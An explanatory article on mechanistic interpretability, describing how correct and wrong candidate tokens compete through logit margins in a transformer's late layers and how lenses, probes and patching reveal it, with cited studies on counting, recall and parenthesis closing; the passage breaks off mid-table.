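# How correct and wrong candidate answers compete in the late layers of a transformer

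## How a transformer turns internal evidence into one token

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one of the highest-scoring tokens. Nearly all such models are transformers, which build up these scores over a stack of layers. The late layers, roughly the last quarter to third of the stack, often contain support for several candidate answers at once. The model may write a wrong answer even when the right one is among them.

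In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, puzzles in which a coin starts heads up and fifty named people in turn either flip it or leave it alone. The model worked through the list step by step and then gave the final side. It got fewer than half of the puzzles right, and 78.6% of its errors came from writing the wrong person's name at some step, although the prompt contained every name. Suppose that at step 40 the list has Matthew but the model writes Alexander.

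Several faults could produce that slip. The model may never have worked out that Matthew comes next, or it may have worked this out in a form its output layer cannot use. Matthew may have had a good score while Alexander had a better one, or some component may have actively pushed Matthew's score down. Distinguishing these faults requires access to the model's internal states, so most of the evidence comes from open models with up to about 32 billion parameters.

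### The residual stream

At every token position, a transformer keeps one long vector called the residual stream. It begins as the embedding, a vector that the model stores for the token at that position. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions (Qwen2.5-7B has 784 heads across all layers), and a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms the information already at the position. Both compute an output from the current stream and add it back in.

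The vector that leaves the last layer is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the heads and MLPs wrote. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture this way. Its experiments used toy models of at most two layers without any MLPs, but the sum follows from how the network is wired, so it holds in large models too. The heads within a layer run in parallel and their outputs add independently. Whatever a component writes stays in the stream unless a later one cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation in some heads and neurons that appear to read a piece of information and write back its negative. So if a head in layer 20 writes support for Alexander, that support is still there at the end unless something removes it. Support for Matthew from another head is added to the same vector without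 displacing it.

### From the stream to a choice

To score each possible next token, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each vocabulary token. The dot product of the normalised vector and a token's column is that token's logit. Any component of the normalised vector at right angles to the column adds nothing to the logit, however large it is, so the vector can encode an answer without raising that answer's logit.

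The softmax converts logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Take the correct token $c$ and a distractor $d$, meaning a wrong candidate. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it drops out of their ratio:

$$\frac{p_c}{p_d} = e^{z_c - z_d} = e^{m}.$$

The margin $m = z_c - z_d$ is the correct token's logit minus the distractor's. The correct token leads when $m$ is positive, and the distractor leads when it is negative. The correct token gets a fraction $1/(1+e^{-m})$ of the two tokens' combined probability, so the odds between them depend only on $m$. As *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes, a constant added to every logit cancels in the difference.

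Because the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the margin is also a sum. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, used this to break down the difference between the logits of "has" and "have" in GPT-2 Small, and traced the model's correct choice to the subject noun of the sentence. Normalisation complicates this breakdown. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, while the now common RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square. Both divisors depend on all the components, so no component's contribution is entirely its own. Researchers deal with this by fixing the divisor at its value from the actual run, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does. The contributions of the embedding and all the layers then add up to the token's final logit.

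Some invented numbers for step 40 show how the sum works. Each row gives what a part of the model adds to the two logits, and the first row covers everything added before the late layers.

| Source | Matthew (correct) | Alexander (distractor) | Effect on margin | Margin so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting stream | 6.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Head A | +3.0 | +2.6 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Head B | +0.5 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
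| Last MLP | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Total | 9.3 | 10.4 | −1.1 | |

Matthew ends 1.1 logits behind Alexander and gets about 25% of the probability that the two names share. Without head B's row, the totals become 8.8 for Matthew and 8.5 for Alexander, and Matthew's share rises to about 57%. Head B put Alexander ahead by raising Alexander's logit more than Matthew's. Head A contributed far more in total than head B but hardly changed the gap between the two names, though it raised both well above the rest of the vocabulary. Only the last MLP lowered Matthew's logit, and by just 0.2.

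The token the model then writes depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding takes the top token, so it picks Alexander at a margin of −1.1 and would also pick it at −0.01. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so the size of the margin matters. Li and colleagues sampled from Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.7, which divides every logit by 0.7. This widens the margin to about −1.57 and cuts Matthew's probability to 17%. They also set top-p to 0.8, which restricts the draw to the smallest set of leading tokens that together reach 80% probability. If the two names hold practically all the probability, Alexander reaches 83% alone and Matthew is excluded from the draw. With head B removed, the same settings would still produce Alexander about 39% of the time. A wrong token in sampled text is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the wrong token was the most probable.

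Contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities, as both Li and colleagues and *IG-Lens* (2026) point out. Head B's contribution of −1.4 lowers Matthew's share from 71% to 38%. If the margin had been +5 before that contribution, the same −1.4 would have lowered the share from 99.3% to 97.3%. A component's effect in percentage points therefore depends partly on how close the candidates already were.

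Researchers commonly describe this as competition between answers, but the word means only that components add vectors to a shared sum and the output step compares the results. Head B computes a function of its input, and on this input the result happens to line up better with the unembedding column for Alexander than with another column.

### Reading a state without changing it

The simplest way to measure numbers like those in the table above is the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a ranking of the vocabulary, and therefore a margin, at every depth. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens shows what is present in a state, which can differ both from what the model will output and from what it uses. Later layers may overwrite the leading token at layer 10, and the model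 may rely on information that doesn't resemble any token.

The lens can also mislead because it assumes that middle layers store information along the same directions as the last layer, and they often do not. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call this representational drift. They also found that the logit lens systematically favours some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network, and that it misleads more in some model families than in others. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), its top tokens in early layers are hard to trust. A distractor's half-logit lead in a middle layer may therefore be an artifact of the lens.

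Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer, which turn the state $h_\ell$ into $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ before the usual logit-lens step. It is trained to match the model's own final output distribution. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses on models including the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. In those two, the tuned lens ranked the eventual output token first at about 20% of positions as early as layer 1, where the logit lens rarely did.

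But a lens trained to predict the model's final output may show that output before the model has computed it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports the criticism that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. If the lens shows Alexander leading in layer 10, the model may already favour Alexander there, or the lens may have picked up a cue that usually precedes this error. Belrose and colleagues found that removing the directions in the stream that mattered most to the lens also tended to change the model's own output disproportionately. This suggests that the lens relies on features the model uses, though it doesn't confirm any single reading. The newer Jacobian lens tries to avoid the problem by not training on the final output. It uses derivatives to estimate how a small change at one layer alters the final state,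 averaged over many prompts. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes it as accounting for the model's average downstream transformation. That average may fit a particular prompt poorly.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on internal states to predict some fact, such as which name belongs at step 40. Because it learns its own direction in the stream and does not have to go through the unembedding, it is well suited to finding a right answer that the output layer cannot read. The same independence makes its success easy to over-interpret. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) points to earlier work in which probes found relevant information that had no causal effect on the output. An accurate probe shows that the answer can be recovered from the state,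 but not that the model recovers it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore recommends targeted interventions before relying on what a probe detects.

Researchers call the measurement in the table's "effect on margin" column direct logit attribution, or the direct contribution of a component. It gives every head and MLP a number from a single run of the model. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much the fixed divisor distorts these numbers. For each head of GPT-2 Small, they compared the number with the true direct effect, which they got by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. On the logit of the correct token, the two differed by 49% of the average true effect. In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the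 difference was zero.

That is a large error, but it bears less on the margin's sign than on its size. With RMSNorm, a different divisor multiplies the whole margin by some positive number. Removing head B's output from the final stream would still put Matthew ahead, only perhaps not by exactly 0.3. (LayerNorm also adds a constant vector that does not rescale, so there a near tie could flip.)

A component's net contribution can also obscure opposing contributions from features within it. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the last layer added 0.7 logits to a margin. Features related to verifying and checking added 3.5 logits, but opposing features, including some for "assume" and similar verbs, cancelled most of that.

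### Changing a state to see what follows

A component's direct contribution leaves out its effects through later components. For this reason, *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for models that score text, calls attribution "purely observational" and treats its disagreement with intervention results as a separate topic. A knockout also captures the indirect effects. Li and colleagues, for instance, set one head's output to zero, let the rest of the model run from there, and measured the change in output probabilities.

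In the example, deleting head B's row by hand gives a margin of +0.3, but a real knockout might give a different result. If the last MLP wrote its −0.2 and +0.4 in response to what head B had put in the stream, those would vanish too and the margin would be +0.9. If some later head makes up for the missing one, the margin might barely change. The knockout measures head B's total effect, and the difference between that and its direct contribution helps show how later components respond to it.

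Zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement, however. The rest of the network may depend on a component's average output, in which case zeroing it also disrupts computations unrelated to Matthew or Alexander. Some researchers substitute the average instead. Belrose and colleagues raise the same concern about the logit lens, which amounts to zeroing every later layer at once. A large effect from removing a component also does not show that the component carried the answer. Li and colleagues found heads in the earliest layers whose removal took both right and wrong predictions to near zero, presumably because everything downstream depends on their output.

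In activation patching, as *MicroLens* (2026) describes it, the researcher overwrites the state at one layer and position with its value from another prompt and measures the effect. For the coin puzzle, the researcher could take a run in which the model correctly writes Matthew, copy its last-position state at, say, layer 22 into the run that goes wrong, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the copied state was enough to change the answer in that setting. The test doesn't show which part of the state caused the change, because the whole vector is copied, and a state from a different prompt may give a different result.

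A method related to patching adds a vector to the existing state instead of replacing it. Haim and McNamee asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B what month comes a given number of months after another. They averaged the last-position states over prompts on which a model answered with one month, did the same for a second month, and added the difference between the averages to new runs. They then measured the change in margin between the old and new answers. Pushing the last position toward another answer worked mainly in about the last third of the layers, while altering the state of the *input* month worked mainly in roughly the first two thirds. In these three models, at least on calendar arithmetic, changes to the stream affect the choice of answer most directly at the last position in the late layers.

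## Whether the right answer is still present when the model gives a wrong one

When Qwen2.5-7B writes "Alexander" although the list has "Matthew", its internal state may still contain the right name. Researchers use at least four standards to decide whether it does, and how much the name's presence matters depends on the standard.

The right answer can still be present in four senses. The loosest is that it is *recoverable*, meaning that a probe trained on the model's states predicts it on failed trials more often than informed guessing would. It is *visible* if the logit lens, applied to an intermediate layer, ranks it near the top of the vocabulary. It is *highly ranked* if its final logit is among the highest and only a little below the winner's. It is *causally used* if changing the part of the state that carries it changes the output accordingly.

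Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting the next. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small counterexample. A model chooses between answers A and B, each of which is right half the time, and its final state perfectly encodes which one is right. The output layer always gives A a logit of 0. It gives B a logit of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model therefore always answers A, and whenever that is wrong, a probe on the final state correctly picks B. The output layer still preserves the information about which answer is right, because B's logit differs between the two cases. So a probe that succeeds where the model fails does not show that the output layer is unable to read the answer.

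A state can affect a model's answer even when the answer is hard to decode from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the total was only weakly decodable from the positions for image regions with objects, but overwriting the states at those positions could change the model's answer. In the last layers, the total was easy to decode from those positions, but attention apparently no longer passed it to the position that produces the answer.

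### Errors with the right answer still in the state

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied procedural hallucinations, their term for a model's failure to report a value that its prompt plainly determines. One of their prompts sets KEY1 to "apple", adds *k* filler tokens, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds *k* more and asks for KEY1. To make the task harder, they scattered the wrong value through the filler twelve times.

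At *k* = 256, Qwen2.5-3B got 20.0% of 800 such prompts right. In 64.1% of its errors, it output a wrong word from a pool of about 50 candidates. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final-layer state at the answer position, using half of the prompts, and tested it on the wrong-candidate errors in the other half. The probe identified the right value in 73.9% of them, compared with 2% for random guessing among 50 words. A probe at layer 18, halfway up the network, was right in only 8.3%, so the value seems to become recoverable at this position quite late.

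The 2% is a lenient baseline, though. Ravulapalli and Chadha, who used a similar task, compare their probes with a guesser that knows which values the prompt contains. That guesser does much better than 2% here, because Karim and colleagues' prompts assign only two or three values. (The second task gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first.)

| Task and filler length | Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy | Final-layer probe on wrong-candidate errors | Guessing among the assigned values |
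|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, *k* = 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% | 50% |
| Two keys, *k* = 512 | 0% | 39.0% | 50% |
| Three values, *k* = 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% | 33% |
| Three values, *k* = 512 | 0% | 12.4% | 33% |

The probe clearly beats the stricter baseline only in the first setting. Even there, the repetition may have helped the probe, since the wrong value occurs a dozen times and the right one once. In the other settings, the state holds some information about the right value, but perhaps not enough to distinguish it from the other candidates.

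The final logits show more clearly whether the right value was in contention. In another run of the two-key task at *k* = 256, the right value trailed the best wrong candidate by about 1.0 logit on average, which corresponds to roughly a quarter of their combined probability. At *k* = 1,024 it trailed by 9.9 logits, so it was hardly in contention, and the model got none of 400 prompts right. The model could still do the task, since it got 399 of the 400 right when Karim and colleagues restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens.

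Another experiment in the same study patched the outputs of single components from runs with harmless filler into runs that failed. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the attention output of layer 33 moved the margin 3.4 logits toward the right value, while the last layer's MLP output moved it 3.3 logits the other way. Late components can evidently determine whether this kind of error occurs. But the helpful attention output came from a run with harmless filler, so the result does not show that the failing run contained the same support for the right value.

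*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a starker contrast between probe results and model outputs. Venkatesh asked five instruction-tuned models to count ten repetitions of "apple" separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly.

In Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe predicted the count with an R² (the share of variance it explains) above 0.99 from the first layer onward. In the logit lens, however, the leading number going into layer 14 was 12, and that layer's MLP replaced it with 8. The right answer, "10", stayed in the lens's top five from there to the end, but 8 outranked it. In the three failing models, the wrong count became fixed at 85 to 93% of the network's depth, and the probe's R² at those layers was still about 0.95 or higher.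 Venkatesh cites earlier work with a similar result for counting letters within a word.

The probe evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Each probe had only thirteen prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions of "apple", and each repetition also made the prompt one token longer. A probe that tracked prompt length would have scored just as well. The lens evidence has a similar weakness. In Llama-3.2-3B, "10" was the leading number just before the decisive MLP in layer 26 for lists of ten, eleven and twelve words, so it matched the true count only for the ten-word list.

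Disabling a late MLP had different effects in the two Llama models. When Venkatesh zeroed the layer-14 MLP in the 1B model, the model still answered 8 for lists of ten, and it answered 16 for lists of twelve. Removing the source of the wrong answer did not bring out the right one. In the 3B model, he replaced the output of the layer-26 MLP with its average over prompts that list ten different words. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 repetitions, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14, which is close to the true count but not always exact. Something count-like, possibly derived from prompt length, was reaching the late layers of this model, and the MLP was overriding it. This is better evidence than the probe's near-perfect score that the right answer is still present.

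### Errors with no right answer to find

In other failures, the model has the facts it needs for the answer but hasn't combined them. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two much larger open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion). In one task, the models had to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, without written working. The researchers put filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, which gives the model extra positions to compute at.

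They then applied the logit lens at each filler position and checked whether the leading number was the first operand (74 for tungsten), the second (6 for carbon) or the sum (80). When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the first operand appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both operands still appeared but the sum was largely missing.

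The model does use these operands. Brauer and colleagues transplanted the stored attention data for the filler positions from a question with a different first operand into the original run. The answer to the other question rose from rank 88 to rank 18. Transplanting only the twelve positions where the lens most often showed the first operand produced 93% of that shift. So the operands were visible and, at least in general, causally used, but when the model got the sum wrong, there was usually no visible right answer for a distractor to outweigh. The lens would miss a sum stored at right angles to the unembedding columns. Switching to a Jacobian lens did not change the result.

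*MechLens* (Gao, 2026) tracked the first token of each right answer through the layers for all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 85.9% of these tokens did not enter the lens's top ten at any intermediate layer, and 64.7% did not enter the top hundred. With a tuned lens, 85.7% stayed outside the top ten.

The share varied widely between models. It was 93.4% in Pythia-6.9B, 89.8% in Gemma-7B, 71.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and only 27.1% in Mistral-7B. It was 77.7% in the larger Qwen2.5-14B and, in a pilot, 37.3% in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Gao links the spread to the models' attention designs, especially Mistral's sliding window, which limits how far back each position can attend. He did not test this by changing the attention, and TruthfulQA questions are far shorter than Mistral's window of 4,096 tokens. Differences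 in training could explain the spread just as well.

Gao calls the overall pattern "late crystallization", meaning that facts become explicit abruptly at the final layer. His count does not quite establish this, because it groups tokens that jump into the top ten at the last layer with tokens that never reach the top ten. It also mixes questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B preferred the true answer only 22% of the time, so the model may never have favoured many of the "late" answers at any layer. TruthfulQA's reference answers are also mostly full sentences, so their first token may carry little information about the fact in question. The study is strong evidence against assuming that a right answer will show up in the middle layers, but it does not estimate how often the right answer was still present when the model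 gave a wrong one.

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024), Jiang, Qi and colleagues asked Llama2-7B-chat for the same fact in several wordings and kept the facts it got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, it correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". When the prompt was "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", the model replied that this was not clear, and the lens gave "mathematics" almost no probability at any layer.

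At the layer where it ranked highest, the right token was first in the lens ranking in 78% of successes but only 31% of failures. It was in the top five in 93% of successes and 57% of failures. In many failures, the right token never ranked high, although the model demonstrably had the fact. In some others, it rose about as high as in successful runs and then dropped in later layers. Both kinds of failure occurred in the same model on the same kind of question.

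Questions that chain several facts can end in something like a tie. To name the capital of the country where a singer was born, a model might first find the country, which researchers call a bridge entity, and then its capital. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied chains of up to four facts in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They read the models' states with Patchscopes, which copies a state into an unrelated prompt so that the model writes out what the state encodes.

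One analysis covered questions where a model knew each individual fact but wrongly answered the question that chained them together, 842 for GPT-J and 1,294 for Llama 3. Even in the deeper layers, the final entity was often hard to decode at the last position, or only about as easy to decode as a bridge entity. When the two are about equally easy to decode, the distractor is the model's own intermediate result.

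The inversion in the title appeared on questions that the models answered correctly. On four-fact chains, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at the last position around layer 4 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's position only around layer 6. If the model worked strictly through the chain, the bridge entity would appear first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early answer is an association evoked by the whole question, something like an intuition. They acknowledge that decoding from such shallow layers is noisy. If their suggestion is right, though, a correct answer in an early state does not mean that the model has worked it out.

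### Why a decodable answer may not be competing

A successful probe is often the main evidence that a right answer competed and lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha checked how well probe results match the model's own scores. Their prompts paired six names with six tasks, added distracting tokens and then asked for one name's task. Fully trained Pythia-1.4B got 272 of 400 prompts wrong, and a probe found the right task in 225 of those errors. The model gave the right task at least a sixth of the probability, the share it would get in an even split among the six, in only 78 of those 225. In the other 147, the probe found the right task even though the model gave it less than a sixth.

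On a separate set of prompts with new wording, the right task ranked second in 43 of 193 errors (22%). It was fairly close to the winning task, with a median gap of 1.6 logits, but in most errors at least one other wrong task also scored above it.

Ravulapalli and Chadha used the same prompts to test whether the final state contained anything that the logits had lost. They trained one decoder on the state and another on the candidates' logits. On errors, the state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%, both close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among six tasks. They detected no difference in how well the two decoders predicted the answer overall. With only 20 training examples per class, the experiment could have missed a modest loss, but it offers no support for the idea that the output layer was discarding an answer clearly present in the state. The contrast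 with the first probe's 225 successes also shows how much a probe's score depends on the layer it reads and on whether the wording is familiar.

A probe may also rely on directions in the state that barely affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed an existing truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and had it label factual statements True or False. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a state into many features of which only a few are active at once. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True–False margin was to them. Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings.

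Removing features that ranked high in importance to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's reading shifted most when the removed features were those that mattered only to the probe. Much of what this probe detected was therefore real information that had little influence on the answer.

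Sometimes the probe detects something correlated with the answer instead of the answer itself. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that when a model reasons in writing, a probe may track the next token instead of the model's eventual conclusion. In a written solution to the coin puzzle, a probe that reads "heads" could be detecting the next word in the reasoning.

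Probes that predict whether an answer is *correct* are even weaker evidence that the right answer is still present. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, built such a detector for Qwen3.5-9B and describe its results as predictive, not mechanistic. Such a detector could flag "Alexander" as an error even if the model's state contained no trace of the right answer, "Matthew".

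The logit lens can also make a token look like a competing answer when it isn't one. If two tokens have similar unembedding columns, a state that raises the logit of one tends to raise the logit of the other. Suppose the columns for "79" and "80" have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, and a state points along the column for "79". If "79" gets a logit of 10, "80" gets 9. "80" would then probably rank second in the vocabulary, even though no component had computed it.

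In counting and arithmetic, the right answer may rank high only because it is close to the wrong one. When Brauer and colleagues' decoding missed the target number, the top tokens were typically another quantity from the same calculation or a number one away from the target. If a model answers 79 and the right answer is 80, one control is to check the rank of "78". If "78" ranks as high as "80", the lens has found support for numbers near 79 but nothing specific to 80.

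### What would show real competition

Convincing evidence that the right answer is still present has to come from the failed run itself. In that run's final logits, the right token should be closer to the winning token than other candidates that are equally plausible in the prompt and equally similar to the winner. Some component should also be raising the right token's logit, so that removing that component's output leaves the token further behind. Finally, removing the distractor's support should produce the right answer rather than a different wrong one. Llama-3.2-1B fails this last test on repeated words, where the removal changed the answer from 8 to 16 or had no effect. Llama-3.2-3B comes much closer to passing, although it was still off by one for lists of ten and twelve.

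The intervention must not supply the answer either. Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B by adding a vector that pointed from the task the model was performing toward another one. Early in training, this repaired 239 of 298 errors when they aimed the vector at the right task, but only 56 when they used the probe's prediction as the target. The 239 repairs show that the later layers respond to a strong push toward a given answer, whatever the state held beforehand. By the end of training, the vector based on the probe's prediction repaired 174 of 271 errors, while a random vector of the same size repaired 21. This is good evidence that the state contained the right answer, since the probe was not given it. It does not show that the unmodified model gave that answer any weight, because the added vector may have amplified information that the later layers would otherwise have ignored.

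Karim and colleagues came closest to testing both sides, using Gemma-2-2b-it. They removed single attention heads in runs with misleading filler, on 159 prompts from the three-value task. Removing one head in layer 25 improved the right value's margin over its competitor by 0.51 logits on average, while removing another in layer 22 worsened it by 0.32. On these prompts, the first head had therefore favoured the distractor and the second the right value. The averages don't show how many answers would have changed.

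## How single heads and neurons raise right and wrong candidates together

Karim and colleagues removed single heads from Gemma-2-2b-it and measured how far each removal shifted the margin between two values. A head can add a lot to both values' logits while barely changing the margin between them. Candidates for the same position are usually of the same type, such as names, digits or closing brackets. Many components encode the type more strongly than the particular answer, so they raise the logits of the right token and its rivals together.

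*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) shows that the type of answer and the specific answer can depend on separate parts of a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers inhibited its internal features for "Dallas", it named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, it produced words that are not capitals. The experiment does not show how often type and answer are separate, because the researchers chose this example from their successes, and their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

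Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a similar division among single heads in Pythia-2.8B. On prompts such as "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", some heads attend mainly to "plays the sport of" and raise basketball about as much as tennis, golf or football. Others attend mainly to the person's name and raise facts associated with that person, whatever the question. One of these heads raises "basketball" even on "Michael Jordan is from the country of". A third group does both. The MLPs at the last position raise many sports at once and, if anything, raise the right one less than the others.

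A wrong sport therefore gets support from the components that respond to the question, a fact about Bryant that doesn't answer the question gets it from the heads that respond to his name, and basketball gets it from both. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that raising wrong answers a little barely increases the training loss, because the softmax turns a large lead in logits into nearly all of the probability. However, they used a generous definition of success, counting a prompt as answered correctly if the right token was among the top ten.

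### The part of a contribution that moves the margin

Suppose a component adds $a_c$ to the correct token's logit and $a_d$ to the distractor's. Its contribution has a common part $k$ and a separating part $s$:

$$k = \frac{a_c + a_d}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{a_c - a_d}{2}.$$

The correct token receives $k + s$ and the distractor receives $k - s$, so the common part $k$ cancels and the margin changes by $2s$.

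In the invented numbers for step 40 of the coin puzzle, head A added 3.0 to Matthew and 2.6 to Alexander, so its common part is 2.8 and its separating part is 0.2. Head B added 0.5 to Matthew and 1.9 to Alexander, so its common part is only 1.2, but its separating part is −0.7.

The common part lifts both names above the rest of the vocabulary. Without it, the model might write "the" or a comma. It can also shrink the margin between the two names at the normalisation step by lengthening the final vector.

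Even a component that writes exactly along the right token's unembedding column can mostly raise the right and wrong candidates together. The columns for "79" and "80" in the previous section are so similar that a component that adds 10 to the right number's logit also adds 9 to its neighbour's. Its common part is therefore 9.5 and its separating part 0.5. To separate the two numbers without raising both, a component would have to write along the difference between their columns.

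How much of a component's contribution is common to two candidates, and how much separates them, also depends on which two are compared. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One MLP neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the tokens for numbers in that range. It therefore raises 158, the right answer, relative to 190, but raises 158 and 160 by similar amounts.

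Neurons this coarse can still pick out one number if their ranges and patterns differ. If one neuron raised every number from 150 to 180 and another raised every number ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get support from both, and a third pattern might leave just one. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. An automated test matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable numerical pattern. They looked for the mechanism only on prompts that the model got right, so their evidence explains the model's correct answers better than its errors.

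### One head for the sum of two names, another for their difference

The clearest example of the split comes from a toy model. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers without MLPs or normalisation on a simplified version of a standard task. In the original task, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In Adhikari's version, the model reads three names drawn from a set of six, such as "John Mary John", followed by a marker at which it answers.

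A model with no attention layer gave each of the six names a probability of about one sixth. A model with one attention layer and a single head gave each of the two names in the prompt about one half. The head attended about equally to both names and copied both, so it raised them above the other four by about the same amount. In the terms above, it had a common part and almost no separating part.

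Adhikari then replaced the single head with two heads of half the width, keeping the number of parameters the same. This model answered every prompt correctly. The first head attended to the first two names, and its output lay closest to the sum of their directions. The second attended to the final name and to the one that was not repeated, and its output lay closest to the right name's direction minus the wrong name's. For example, if the first head adds 3 to both names' logits, and the second adds 3 to the right name's logit and subtracts 3 from the wrong name's, the totals are 6 and 0.

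The split between the heads is not complete, as Adhikari notes that the second head also writes somewhat along the sum and along the right name alone. The split also depends on information about word order. Without it, accuracy fell to about 70% and both heads attended in much the same way. The model was trained on all 60 possible sequences, so its perfect score only means that it learned those 60. A pretrained model uses the same heads for many other tasks, and nothing forces it to keep these two functions in separate heads.

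### Choosing among one, two, three and four closing parentheses

The most detailed evidence about components that raise right and wrong candidates together comes from *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether seven models could close the right number of parentheses in a line of Python. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to three with about seven billion. Each prompt had a comment that the code would print a three-digit number, followed by the start of a line such as "print(str(str(454", which the model had to complete with ")))".

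The tokenizers of all seven models store one, two, three and four closing parentheses as four different tokens. This gives four sub-tasks, each with one of these tokens as the right answer and the other three as distractors. Rai and colleagues generated 350 prompts per sub-task to analyse the components and kept 150 for testing. All the models scored at or near 100% when one or two parentheses were needed, but their results diverged when three or four were needed.

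To find which components helped, Rai and colleagues multiplied the output of each attention head and each MLP neuron at the last position by the unembedding. They scored a component as correct on a prompt if it gave the right token at least as high a logit as each of the three distractors. The two right-hand columns count the heads that were correct on at least 70% of the prompts in a sub-task.

| Model | Accuracy, three needed | Accuracy, four needed | Heads accurate on one sub-task | Heads accurate on two or more |
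|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 38 | 4 |
| Llama2-7B | 100% | 1% | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98% | 87% | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% | 23 | 4 |

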